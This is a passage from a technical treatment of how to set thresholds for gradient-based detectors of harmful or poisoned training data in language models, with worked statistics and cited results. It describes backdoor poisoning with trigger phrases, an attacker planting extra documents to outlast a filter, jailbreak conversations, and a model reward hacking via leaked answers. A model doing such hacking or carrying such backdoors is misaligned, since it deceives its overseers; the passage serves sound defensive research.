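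Sheta and Masoudi report both the AUC and the true-positive rate at 10% false positives, which allows a rough check on a gradient detector. They scored each conversation in several ways. One used the highest score of any single user message, another used scores for groups of consecutive messages, and a third used the score for all the messages joined into one text.

| Model and scoring | AUC | Predicted true-positive rate | Measured true-positive rate |
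|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single messages | 0.810 | 48% | 51% |
| Llama, groups of three | 0.761 | 39% | 40% |
| Llama, all messages joined | 0.738 | 35% | 32% |
| Qwen, single messages | 0.561 | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen, all messages joined | 0.591 | 17% | 10% |

The equal-variance prediction is close in four of the five rows. In the last row it is badly wrong and would have led to the wrong choice of scoring method. Joining all the messages gave Qwen its highest AUC of any scoring method but its lowest true-positive rate, no better than flagging at random. The check also doesn't cover false-positive rates below 10%. Errors in the assumed shape matter more at 1%, where the true-positive rate depends on the tails of the distributions.

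An AUC alone is not enough to justify a threshold, because it averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, including rates like 50% that would be unacceptable when screening training data. Reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, tolerable false-positive rate is more useful. *MBA* (2018), a paper on training classifiers, describes the corresponding goal, the Neyman–Pearson criterion, as seeking the highest detection probability while limiting the false-alarm rate. The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* ranks methods for detecting unsafe conversations by their true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

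This measure needs many benign examples, because only the highest-scoring 1% of them determine the threshold. That is about 20 examples out of 2,000, or one or two out of 183. An AUC uses every score, so it varies much less in a small test. Reporting both is sensible, along with the number of examples in each group.

### Precision-recall curves and the mix of test data

The relative numbers of harmful and benign updates affect precision but not the ROC curve, which plots the fraction flagged within each group. In the example with ten scores, a threshold of 0.22 flags four harmful updates and one benign one, so precision is 80%. If there were ten benign updates at each benign score instead of one, the ROC curve and its AUC of 0.80 would stay the same, but precision at that threshold would fall to 29%, because it would flag four harmful updates and ten benign ones.

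A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, another name for the true-positive rate, over all thresholds. Average precision, a common summary of the curve, is the mean of the precision values at each harmful update's place in the ranking. For the ten scores, this is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.625)/5, or about 0.84. With ten times as many benign updates, it falls to 0.53. Average precision estimates the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the base rate, while its AUC is about one half whatever the base rate.

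AUPRC is much lower when harmful updates are rare. Under the equal-variance model, a detector with an AUC of 0.865 has an AUPRC of about 0.86 when half of the updates are harmful, as in the insecure-code test, but about 0.13 when 1% are harmful. An AUPRC is therefore nearly meaningless without a base rate, and AUPRCs from datasets with different base rates are not comparable.

The kind of benign data matters as well as the amount, and it also affects the AUC. Sheta and Masoudi first tested GradSafe on 537 attack conversations and 183 harmless ones that a language model had written about topics such as cooking and travel. They then replaced the harmless set with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, chosen to match the attacks in length. With messages in groups of three, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.76, and average precision from 0.99 to 0.43. The base rate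 also fell, from 75% to 21%, but this explains little of the drop in average precision. If the AUC had stayed at 0.98, the equal-variance model predicts that average precision would still have been about 0.95. Real users ask for role-play, discuss sensitive subjects and sometimes paste in jailbreak prompts, and the gradients of such messages are more similar to those of attacks. Label errors may also account for some of the drop, because Sheta and Masoudi found jailbreak templates among the WildChat conversations and kept them in, so a few of those conversations probably were attacks.

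*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison on training data. Its benchmark hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chats, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC below 0.01. The reference examples come from the same unsafe datasets as the hidden ones. In a harder version, the benign data also includes refusals and other safe responses to harmful requests. Developers often add such responses to training data to make a model safer. The figures below are averages over several unsafe datasets, and the first four methods use a Llama model with about a billion weights.

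| Method | What it compares | AUPRC, ordinary chats | AUPRC, safe responses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad Dot | Gradients, by dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 |
| Grad Sim | Gradients, by cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| LESS | Gradients, adjusted for Adam | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Rep-Sim | Activations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| WildGuard | Text, with a trained classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

All the scores based on gradients or activations fell sharply, while WildGuard's barely changed. The added examples also lowered the base rate, but that cannot be the main cause, because the same change applied to WildGuard. Jiao and colleagues found many safe responses among the 100 examples that the attribution methods scored highest. A refusal to explain how to pick a lock shares its topic and much of its style with lock-picking instructions, so a reference built only from unsafe examples gives both high scores. He and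 colleagues subtracted safe answers from the reference to address this problem, but none of the gradient scores in the table does that.

The gradient scores did no better on a larger model. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Grad Sim had an AUPRC of 0.567 without the safe responses and 0.442 with them. Rep-Sim's AUPRC fell from a nearly perfect 0.989 to 0.585 when the safe responses were added, so the easier test without them would have been misleading on its own.

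DATE-LM labels examples by origin, and its comparison favours WildGuard because the hidden examples are overtly unsafe, which is what a content classifier is meant to detect. Section 2's results on career advice already suggest this explanation. Detection still had some practical value, since models became safer when Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*, which presents an activation-based method, notes that existing benchmarks such as DATE-LM rely on deliberately poisoned datasets. Goodfire instead studied a harmful behaviour that arose by itself while the OLMo 2 models were trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Such harm may be harder to find because nobody added a distinct set of bad examples to the data.

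A test set should contain the benign data that the detector will process in use, especially the data it is most likely to flag by mistake. For a safety detector, that means refusals, discussions of crime in fiction or news, and text in the same format as the reference answers. Reporting the false-positive rate for each group is useful because the average can be low even when the detector flags most refusals.

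### How batches dilute the signal

The results so far are for single examples or conversations. Developers often have only the gradient of a whole batch, because per-example gradients take more compute. A batch's dot-product score is an average over its examples, and averaging weakens the signal faster than it reduces the noise.

Suppose a batch has B examples with independent scores, one of them harmful. Measure scores in standard deviations, with a mean of 0 for benign examples and d′ for harmful ones. The harmful example raises the batch's mean score by d′/B. The standard deviation of an average of B independent scores is 1/√B. Dividing the first by the second gives the separation between batches with one harmful example and clean ones:

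batch d′ = (d′/B) / (1/√B) = d′/√B

Starting from the best insecure-code result, the equal-variance model gives these figures:

| Batch size | d′ | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.865 | 22% |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 3.8% |
| 32 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 2.0% |
| 128 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 1.4% |

A detector that works fairly well on single examples is almost useless at a batch size of 128. Using the cosine doesn't help, because it raises the scores of harmful and clean batches by about the same factor. The scores rise because the cosine divides by the length of the batch's gradient, which is shorter than the gradients of the individual examples, whose differences partly cancel.

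With k harmful examples in the batch, the separation is k times as large. A batch of 128 would need about 11 harmful examples to be as easy to recognise as one harmful example scored alone. Batch scores can therefore catch a block of bad data, such as a poisoned file that the training code reads in order, but shuffling the same file into a large dataset could hide it.

The formula is optimistic if the examples within each batch resemble one another, for instance because each batch comes from one source. Their scores then rise and fall together, and averaging removes less of the noise. If scores within a batch have a correlation of ρ, the separation becomes

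batch d′ = d′ / √(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

With B at 128, a correlation of only 0.05 lowers the batch d′ from 0.14 to 0.05.

A developer who can score every example separately could flag a batch whenever its highest score passes a threshold. This avoids the averaging but gives each batch 128 chances of a false alarm, so the threshold has to be much higher. At a false-positive rate of 1% of batches, the model predicts a true-positive rate of about 2.3%, which is hardly better than 1.4%. The main advantage of scoring examples separately is that the developer can remove the few suspicious ones and keep the rest of the batch.

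A similar loss occurs within a single text. Sheta and Masoudi found that adding more of a conversation to the scored text usually hurt detection on Llama. In conversations with at least seven user messages, scoring the messages separately and keeping the highest score gave an AUC of 0.86, while joining them all gave 0.74. The formula for batches predicts 0.66 or less, so the loss was smaller than for one harmful item among independent ones. This is plausible because an attacker's messages often work towards the same goal, and more than one may carry the signal. Sheta and Masoudi also tried subtracting a baseline score for the surrounding conversation, but this lowered the AUC for groups of three messages from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72, apparently because it removed some of the signal too.

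In a training example, ordinary words dilute the harmful signal. Pan and colleagues were concerned about this in long harmful answers, so they developed the method in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*. It compares training examples with a small set of unsafe ones by their gradients or hidden states (internal activations), and reduces the noise from neutral words in both. In tests on finding jailbreaks and gender bias, it outperformed earlier attribution methods and the best existing detectors, most of which were moderation classifiers. DATE-LM's comparison, in which WildGuard beat every gradient score, did not include this method. Testing it with safe refusals in the benign data would show whether reducing this noise is enough, because a refusal can also repeat the dangerous words of the request.

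## Choosing an operating point from costs and base rates

The operating point is the pair of true-positive and false-positive rates that a threshold yields. The best point depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which depends on what the developer does with a flagged update.

### What a flag triggers

There are at least five possible responses:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Drop the example | The model loses one useful example |
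| Down-weight the example | The model loses part of a useful example |
| Project out the harmful component | The step loses the part of its gradient that points in the harmful direction |
| Send the example to a person | A few minutes of the reviewer's time |
| Halt the run | Idle hardware and a delay, perhaps of hours |

A false alarm that halts a run costs far more than one that drops an example, so halting needs a much higher threshold.

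Down-weighting flagged examples, which means multiplying their loss by a number between 0 and 1, does not justify a lower threshold than dropping them. With a weight of 0.3, a false alarm does about 70% as much damage as dropping a benign example would, and a correct flag prevents about 70% of the harm. The ratio of the two stays the same, and so does the best threshold. Down-weighting makes sense mainly when harm is not proportional to exposure, for instance if training on an example at half strength does much less than half the damage.

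Human review is weakest on examples that look harmless, which is where gradient detectors are most useful. A reviewer who reads a flagged packing list, for example, will probably approve it. Review works better when the harm is visible in the text or when the reviewer has other evidence, such as the results of a short training run on the flagged data.

### Projection as a milder response

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, keep the flagged data and edit its gradient. Their method protects a model while a customer's data fine-tunes it. Each step uses two gradients: g_user, from a batch of the customer's examples, and g_align, from a batch of trusted examples that pair harmful requests with safe answers. If the dot product of the two is negative, training on the customer's batch would make the safe answers less likely. SafeGrad then replaces g_user with

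g′ = g_user − (g_user · g_align / |g_align|²) g_align

For example, if g_user is (3, −2) and g_align is (1, 2), their dot product is −1 and the squared length of g_align is 5. The new gradient is (3.2, −1.6). Its dot product with g_align is zero, so to a first approximation the customer's batch now has no effect on the safe answers. SafeGrad also adds g_align to every step, corrected or not, so the model keeps training on safe behaviour.

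SafeGrad is a gradient-direction detector with a threshold of zero. Its reference gradient represents safe behaviour, so low scores are suspicious. The cosine between the customer-data gradient and the reference was only 0.02 with clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. Some clean batches therefore probably fall below zero by chance, and a zero threshold would flag too much ordinary data if the response were deletion. But SafeGrad only projects out the conflicting component. At a cosine of −0.05, this shortens the gradient by only about 0.1%, so a false alarm has almost no effect on the update.

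Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with harmful examples mixed into the data. These are the results when 20% of the data was harmful:

| Method | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Accuracy on the customer's task | Computing cost (GB-hours of GPU memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1% | 94.4% | 7.3 |
| Safe examples mixed into the data | 32.7% | 93.8% | not given |
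| SafeGrad with the usual loss | 11.7% | 93.7% | 14.4 |
| Full SafeGrad | 4.4% | 93.5% | 27.7 |

The full version computes g_align from a different loss, which penalises any departure from the original model's probabilities on the trusted examples. This loss accounts for part of the improvement and much of the extra computation. The second and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of projection, but they also differ in how they supply safe examples. Mixing 100 safe examples into 1,000 others puts about one in each batch of ten, while SafeGrad uses a separate batch of safe examples at every step. A run with separate safe batches but no projection would distinguish the two effects.

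Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, go further and constrain every update instead of flagging some. They first train the model briefly on clean data and find, for each weight matrix, the K output directions in which this training changed it most. During reinforcement learning, they project every gradient onto those trusted directions and discard the rest. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems whose prompts leaked the answer, the loophole that the hint-swap test above was designed to expose. The table shows the true reward, measured with the loophole closed.

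| Training method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

This method treats every step as suspect, so it has no threshold to set, but choosing K involves a similar trade-off. A smaller K blocks more shortcuts but also restricts what the model can learn. With K at 5 or 10, the model began hacking after about 200 steps, while with K at 1 it had not fully learned the shortcut after 400. The restriction did no visible harm here, since even K = 1 gave a higher peak than ordinary training. That may not hold for tasks that require learning something the clean warm-up did not cover, and the evidence comes from one small model and one task.

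### The threshold that minimises cost

When the response is all or nothing, the best threshold follows from three quantities: the base rate π, the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss. Suppose an update has score x. Let h(x) be the height of the harmful updates' score distribution at x, and b(x) the height of the benign updates' distribution. Leaving the update alone is a mistake if it is harmful, and flagging it is a mistake if it is benign. Flagging is therefore cheaper on average when

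π × h(x) × cost of a miss > (1 − π) × b(x) × cost of a false alarm

Dividing both sides by π × b(x) × cost of a miss gives the rule

h(x) / b(x) > β, where β = ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the score is of harmful updates than of benign ones. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it for signal detection in 1954. Their version also counts the benefits of correct decisions, adding the benefit of a correct pass to the cost of a false alarm and the benefit of a correct flag to the cost of a miss. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so a developer can specify how many false alarms are as bad as one miss without pricing either mistake in money.

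An equivalent rule is to flag an update when its probability of being harmful exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which is the form that *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for rare classes, uses. If a miss costs as much as 10 false alarms, the developer should flag any update with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being harmful.

β is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. If the developer lowers the threshold slightly past x, the true-positive rate rises in proportion to h(x) and the false-positive rate in proportion to b(x), so the slope there is h(x)/b(x). Where the curve is steeper than β, lowering the threshold saves more than it costs. Where it is flatter, the developer has gone too far.

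A curve drawn from real scores is a staircase, so the developer compares its outer corners. In the earlier example with ten scores, a threshold of 0.35 catches 40% of harmful updates with no false alarms, a threshold of 0.22 catches 80% with 20% false alarms, and a threshold of 0.10 catches all of them with 60% false alarms. The slope is 2 between the first two points and 0.5 between the last two. The best threshold is therefore 0.35 if β is above 2, 0.22 if β is between 0.5 and 2, and 0.10 if β is below 0.5.

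### A worked example

Under the equal-variance model, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises in a straight line with the score, and the best threshold is

c = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

in standard deviations above the benign mean. Take the d′ of 1.56 from the best insecure-code result and suppose that 1% of updates are harmful, so that (1 − π)/π is 99. If a miss costs 10 false alarms, β is 9.9 and c is 0.78 + 2.29/1.56, or about 2.25. The table gives the resulting rates for this and three other cost ratios. The last column compares the total cost of mistakes with the cost of flagging nothing or flagging everything, whichever is cheaper.

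| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Precision | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 61% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 1.2% | 25% | 17% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 22% | 78% | 3.5% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 76% | 99% | 1.3% | 12% |

The first row shows the result of maximising accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. Flagging nothing is already 99% accurate, so the detector hardly ever flags anything. At 100 to 1, about 28 of every 29 flags are mistakes even at the best threshold. Low precision alone therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is badly set.

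The saving is greatest when β is near 1, where flagging everything and flagging nothing have about the same expected cost. As β moves further from 1, the costs and the base rate largely determine whether to flag an update, and a score this weak can seldom change that decision. A developer can calculate β before building the detector, and if β is 99, a detector with a d′ of 1.56 is not worth running.

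Developers seldom know the base rate to within a factor of ten, and this uncertainty affects the threshold as much as uncertainty about costs does. If harmful updates make up 0.1% of the data instead of 1%, a developer who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm should use the threshold from the 10-to-1 row, which lowers the true-positive rate from 78% to 25%.

The best threshold also depends on the shape of the score distributions. Section 3 described three pairs of distributions with the same AUC of 0.865. With a base rate of 1% and a cost ratio of 10 to 1, the best threshold catches 25% of harmful updates if harmful and benign scores are equally spread out. If harmful scores are twice as spread out as benign ones, it catches 50%, with a precision of 41%. If they are half as spread out, the likelihood ratio never exceeds 5.5, which is below β, so the best policy is to flag nothing.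 Calculating the total cost at each threshold from real labelled scores is safer than relying on d′, provided there are enough scores at the high end.

### The base-rate fallacy

Most flags from an accurate detector can be wrong if what it detects is rare, though people tend to expect otherwise. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who do not. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Among a million people, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 who are ill but also gives a positive result for about 10,000 who are healthy.

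Axelsson imagines software that watches for break-ins at a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects about ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if the software catches every intrusion, its false-positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, raising the true-positive rate from 70% to 100% increases the share of real alarms only from 58% to 67%. Axelsson concludes that developers should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect, not the number of records they screen. Several systems with published results had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high by this standard.

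False alarms can also make people take later alarms less seriously. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators would already have lost faith in a system if half its alarms were false. A reviewer who has cleared 30 flagged examples in a row may well read the next one less carefully, and the true-positive rate of the detector and reviewer together would then be lower than that of the detector alone.

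*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma: acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies. A comparable approach for training data is to wait until several flags come from the same source. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 22%, a file of 100 benign examples averages one flag, and a file of 100 harmful ones averages 22. A developer who acts only on files with five or more flags will act on about 0.3% of clean files and nearly all wholly harmful ones. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a clean file shares the format of the reference answers, many of its examples may be falsely flagged together.

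### How few harmful documents an attacker needs

Base rates can be even lower in training data than in Axelsson's logs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether Llama-3.1-8B learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples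 to 100,000.

The same operating point can be impractical for human review but acceptable for deletion. Suppose a dataset of a million documents contains 250 harmful ones, a base rate of 0.025%. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% flags about 10,000 benign documents. If it also catches all 250 harmful ones, its precision is 2.4%. With the 22% true-positive rate that a d′ of 1.56 predicts, it catches 55 and its precision is about 0.5%. Reviewing the flagged documents at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. Deleting them all would remove about 1% of the data, which few developers would notice.

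Deletion and review also differ in how their costs change as datasets grow. Suppose a dataset becomes ten times as large while the number of harmful documents stays at 250. The base rate falls to a tenth, which on its own would multiply β by ten. For deletion, each benign document is now a smaller part of the whole, so losing one matters about a tenth as much, and the two changes roughly cancel. For review, the time spent per document stays the same, so β becomes ten times as large and the threshold has to rise.

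Souly and colleagues' results also conflict with the assumption behind β that every miss does equal harm. If 250 documents implant the behaviour and 100 do not, a filter that leaves 100 in the data has already prevented the attack, and removing the rest adds little. An attacker who expects a filter can plant more documents. The table shows what leaving only 100 would require, using an illustrative d′ of 1.56.

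| Harmful documents planted | True-positive rate needed | False-positive rate at d′ = 1.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 9.6% |
| 500 | 80% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 39% |

The d′ comes from insecure code and may be quite different for poisoned documents. The developer would also need a reference direction for the hidden behaviour, which is hard to find without knowing what the attacker planted. But some misses may do no lasting damage. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

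### When flagging too much makes a model less safe

So far, a false alarm has meant losing a useful example. Reddy and colleagues measured what happens when such losses accumulate. They removed between 5% and 40% of Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, starting with those their gradient score ranked most suspect. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the rest and attacked it with GCG, an automated method that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. For comparison, they repeated the test after instead removing the examples that a language model rated least safe on a scale from 0 to 5. The table gives the mean attack success rates over three training runs, with standard errors.

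| Share of data removed | By gradient score | By the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% ± 1.5 | 38.0% ± 1.5 |
| 5% | 35.0% ± 1.5 | 36.3% ± 1.9 |
| 10% | 33.7% ± 1.2 | 35.0% ± 1.5 |
| 20% | 30.3% ± 0.3 | 39.0% ± 1.6 |
| 40% | 39.0% ± 0.6 | 43.0% ± 2.5 |

Removing a random 20% of the examples gave 40.0% ± 0.6, so the improvement at that level came from which examples the gradient score selected, not from having less data. But removing 40% by gradient score left the model as easy to attack as the unfiltered one, so removing more suspect data is not always safer.

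Reddy and colleagues suggest that, past a certain point, a filter starts to remove data that supports safety. Consistent with this, when the gradient score removed 20% of the data overall, it removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets of harmful or adversarial requests and their responses. One removed example was a plain refusal to help share illegal pornography. Jiao and colleagues found the same kind of false alarm in their benchmark. These removals did not prevent the improvement at 20%, but removing more of the two subsets may have contributed to the reversal at 40%.

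At the 20% level, the judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples in each of several unrelated subsets, including maths, code and tables. Random choice would produce such even rates, and the method did choose at random among examples with equal ratings. If most of the dataset had the safest rating, the judge flagged only about 5% of it as unsafe, and roughly three-quarters of what it removed at the 20% level was random. That would explain why its result of 39.0% is so close to the 40.0% for random removal. It would also make the judge a weak baseline for the gradient score once the sweep removes more than about 5% of the dataset, because the judge's ratings don't distinguish between the remaining examples.

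By the same reasoning, most of the judge's removals at 40% were random, and the resulting model's attack success rate was 5 points above the unfiltered model's. Part of the rise at 40% may therefore come from losing data in general. Random removal at 40% would test this. Random removal at 20% gave mixed results. Attack success rose by 4 points for a Qwen model, barely changed for an OLMo model and fell by 2 points for a larger Llama.

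Over-flagging can also reduce capability, though the gradient filter showed little sign of this when it removed 20% of the data. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, went from 33.4% to 32.6%, and its score for following instructions went from 43.8% to 43.4%, both within the margin of error. When Reddy and colleagues instead used the harmful-minus-safe score to remove the same share, Llama's GSM8K score fell to 23.5%. This drop may be partly chance, because the 23.5% figure has a standard error of 4.9 points and the other models showed no similar drop. If the drop is real, two filters that remove equally many examples can differ greatly in how much their false alarms reduce capability.

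The β rule cannot predict a reversal like the one at 40%, because it assumes that the hundred-thousandth false alarm does as much harm as the first. A sweep measures the final model directly, so it doesn't require that assumption, or any labels, base rate or cost ratio. But it takes many training runs. This one took 12 for the gradient filter, plus three for the unfiltered baseline. A developer of a large model might run the sweep on a small model and reuse the result. Reddy and colleagues removed the same 20% for four models, and attack success fell in all of them. They ran the full sweep on only one, however, so the best fraction for the others is unknown.

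### Capping the false-positive rate instead

When a developer can state neither the base rate nor the costs, the usual alternative is the Neyman–Pearson criterion from section 3, which maximises the true-positive rate under a cap, α, on the false-positive rate. Swets and colleagues consider this reasonable when one can say that a certain false-positive rate is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable.

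Capping the false-positive rate suits gradient detectors mainly because setting the threshold takes only benign updates, which are plentiful. Harmful updates are needed only to measure how many the detector catches. The cap can also come with a guarantee. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, warn that a threshold whose false-positive rate is exactly α on a sample is likely to exceed α on new data, sometimes by a lot. Their algorithm chooses a somewhat stricter threshold so that the true rate stays below α with high probability. *Imbalanced classification* lists the lack of such a guarantee and the need to know the costs as weaknesses of choosing thresholds by cost.

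However, a cap on the false positive rate doesn't account for how rare harmful updates are. A 1% cap allows 10 false alarms among 1,000 benign updates and 10,000 among a million, regardless of how many harmful updates there are. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, addresses this directly. The usual caps of 1% or 5% are also conventions that don't reflect how serious a mistake would be.

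Deriving the cap from the reviewers' capacity can make it less arbitrary. If they can check 200 false alarms per million documents, α is 0.02%. At that cap, a detector with a d′ of 1.56 has a true-positive rate of only 2.4%, so it would find about 6 of 250 harmful documents. This calculation shows, before anyone starts reviewing, that the detector is too weak for the job.

A cap on the false-positive rate also implies a cost ratio between misses and false alarms, which is useful for judging a threshold that someone else has chosen. With a d′ of 1.56, a false-positive rate of 1% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 11 at the threshold. If 1% of updates are harmful, this threshold is optimal only if a miss is about 9 times as bad as a false alarm. If 0.025% are harmful, a miss must be about 360 times as bad. A developer who considers a missed backdoor 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm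 should not accept a 1% cap in the second case, because it flags too few updates.

The inputs to the cost rule are often guesses, so its answer may look more precise than they justify, but the rule makes those guesses explicit so that other people can dispute them. A developer can sensibly combine the rule with a cap by choosing a cap it can sustain, calculating the cost ratio this implies for a high and a low estimate of the base rate, and changing the cap if the ratios look absurd.

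### Two thresholds with a person in between

A developer can also set two thresholds, pass updates below the lower one, drop those above the upper one and send the rest to a person. Swets and colleagues suggest using several thresholds when the possible responses range from mild to severe. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) extends the Neyman–Pearson approach to two thresholds, chosen to limit both kinds of error while leaving as few cases undecided as possible. The method doesn't require the base rate, but it does require labelled examples of both harmful and benign updates.

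A weak detector leaves many updates undecided. Suppose d′ is 1.56 and the developer wants to drop at most 1% of benign updates and pass at most 1% of harmful ones without review. Under the equal-variance model, 77% of benign updates fall between the two thresholds. If both limits are raised to 10%, 29% still do.

Costs can also determine the two thresholds. Suppose that a review costs 1 unit and always gives the right answer, that wrongly dropping an example costs 5, and that a miss costs 100. Review is then cheaper than passing an example when the chance that its update is harmful exceeds 1%, and dropping is cheaper than review when that chance exceeds 80%. If wrongly dropping an example costs less than a review, however, review is never the cheapest option, because dropping always costs less. This is probably the usual situation in a dataset of a million ordinary documents. Review is more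 worthwhile when wrongly discarding the flagged item would be a large loss, as with a customer's whole dataset, a scarce set of expert answers, or a training run that the developer is about to halt.

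## Setting a threshold from clean reference data

To turn a chosen false-positive rate into a threshold, a developer finds the score that this share of benign updates exceeds. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n benign updates like those that the detector will screen. They form the calibration set, and none of them may also serve to build the reference direction.
2. Score them at the current checkpoint (the model's weights at the time of screening), with the same layers, projection and optimiser state as in screening.
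3. Multiply the target rate α by n + 1 and round down. Call the result k.
4. Sort the scores from high to low and use the kth as the threshold. Flag every new update that scores above it.

With 1,000 clean updates and a target of 1%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest clean score.

The calibration updates have to match the screened ones in batch size as well as content. If the detector will score batches of 32, then 1,000 clean calibration scores require 32,000 examples. Averaging over a batch shrinks the standard deviation of benign scores by a factor of √32, so a threshold 2.3 standard deviations above the mean for single examples would be 13 standard deviations above it for batches, and the detector would almost never flag anything.

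### Why random directions are the wrong comparison

If benign gradients pointed in random directions, a developer could calculate the threshold from geometry and skip calibration, because the distribution of the gradients' cosines with any reference would be known in advance. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a short derivation. If the reference is the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean cosine is zero. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) adds that for large d the angles follow a normal distribution around 90 degrees.

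Real gradients all come from one model, usually on text in the same few languages and formats, so they share whatever changes that text tends to produce. If their directions were random, the cosines for a model with a million trainable weights would have a standard deviation of 0.001, and only 1% of benign updates would have a cosine above 0.0023.

Kim and colleagues, whose experiments with rewritten question sets showed how strongly gradients respond to answer format, use a simple model of this sharing. They treat the gradient of each example in a dataset, scaled to length 1, as a common direction μ plus independent noise:

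g = √c μ + √(1 − c) × noise

Here c is the average cosine between two examples from the same dataset, so the average cosine with a reference direction r is √c × cos(μ, r). For answers in the same format, they found a cosine of about 0.4 between common directions. If c is 0.05 and the reference consists of many such answers, the average benign score is 0.22 × 0.4, or about 0.09, which is 90 times the spread that the random-direction model predicts. Averaging more reference answers does not help, because it removes their noise and keeps what they share. With a single reference answer, the average benign score would be only 0.02.

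Scores for some benign data do centre on zero. In the same experiments, pairs of datasets that shared neither a task nor a class of format had an average corrected cosine of −0.001. Ordinary training data includes some types whose scores centre on zero and others whose scores don't, so its scores are more widely spread overall than those of any one type.

### Centring and grouping

Centring removes what the reference has in common with ordinary data. The developer averages the gradients of some clean updates outside the calibration set, calls the result m, and uses r − m as the reference. Under the dot product, an update g then scores

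g · (r − m) = g · r − g · m

The harmful-minus-safe rule from He and colleagues has the same form, but uses safe answers to harmful requests in place of ordinary data. Under the dot product, subtracting m from the update instead of the reference doesn't change which updates are flagged. Since (g − m) · r is g · r minus a constant, the scores and the threshold all shift by the same amount.

A single average cannot cancel a component that only some updates have, such as a format. One cutoff can then affect different kinds of data very unevenly, as it did with LESS, the method for selecting fine-tuning data. LESS selected the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples by gradient similarity to a target test. Kim and colleagues sorted its published selections by format. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the share of single-letter answers was 3.7 times as high in the selection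 as in the pool, while the share of long answers was 0.2 times as high. LESS therefore selected about 18% of the single-letter answers and 1% of the long ones. The target was a skill, not a harmful behaviour, but a detector whose reference answers share a format would probably have the same problem.

The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. Suppose that 20% of benign updates share the reference's format and have a mean score of 0.08, while the rest have a mean of zero. In both groups, the standard deviation is 0.02 and harmful updates score 0.06 higher than benign ones.

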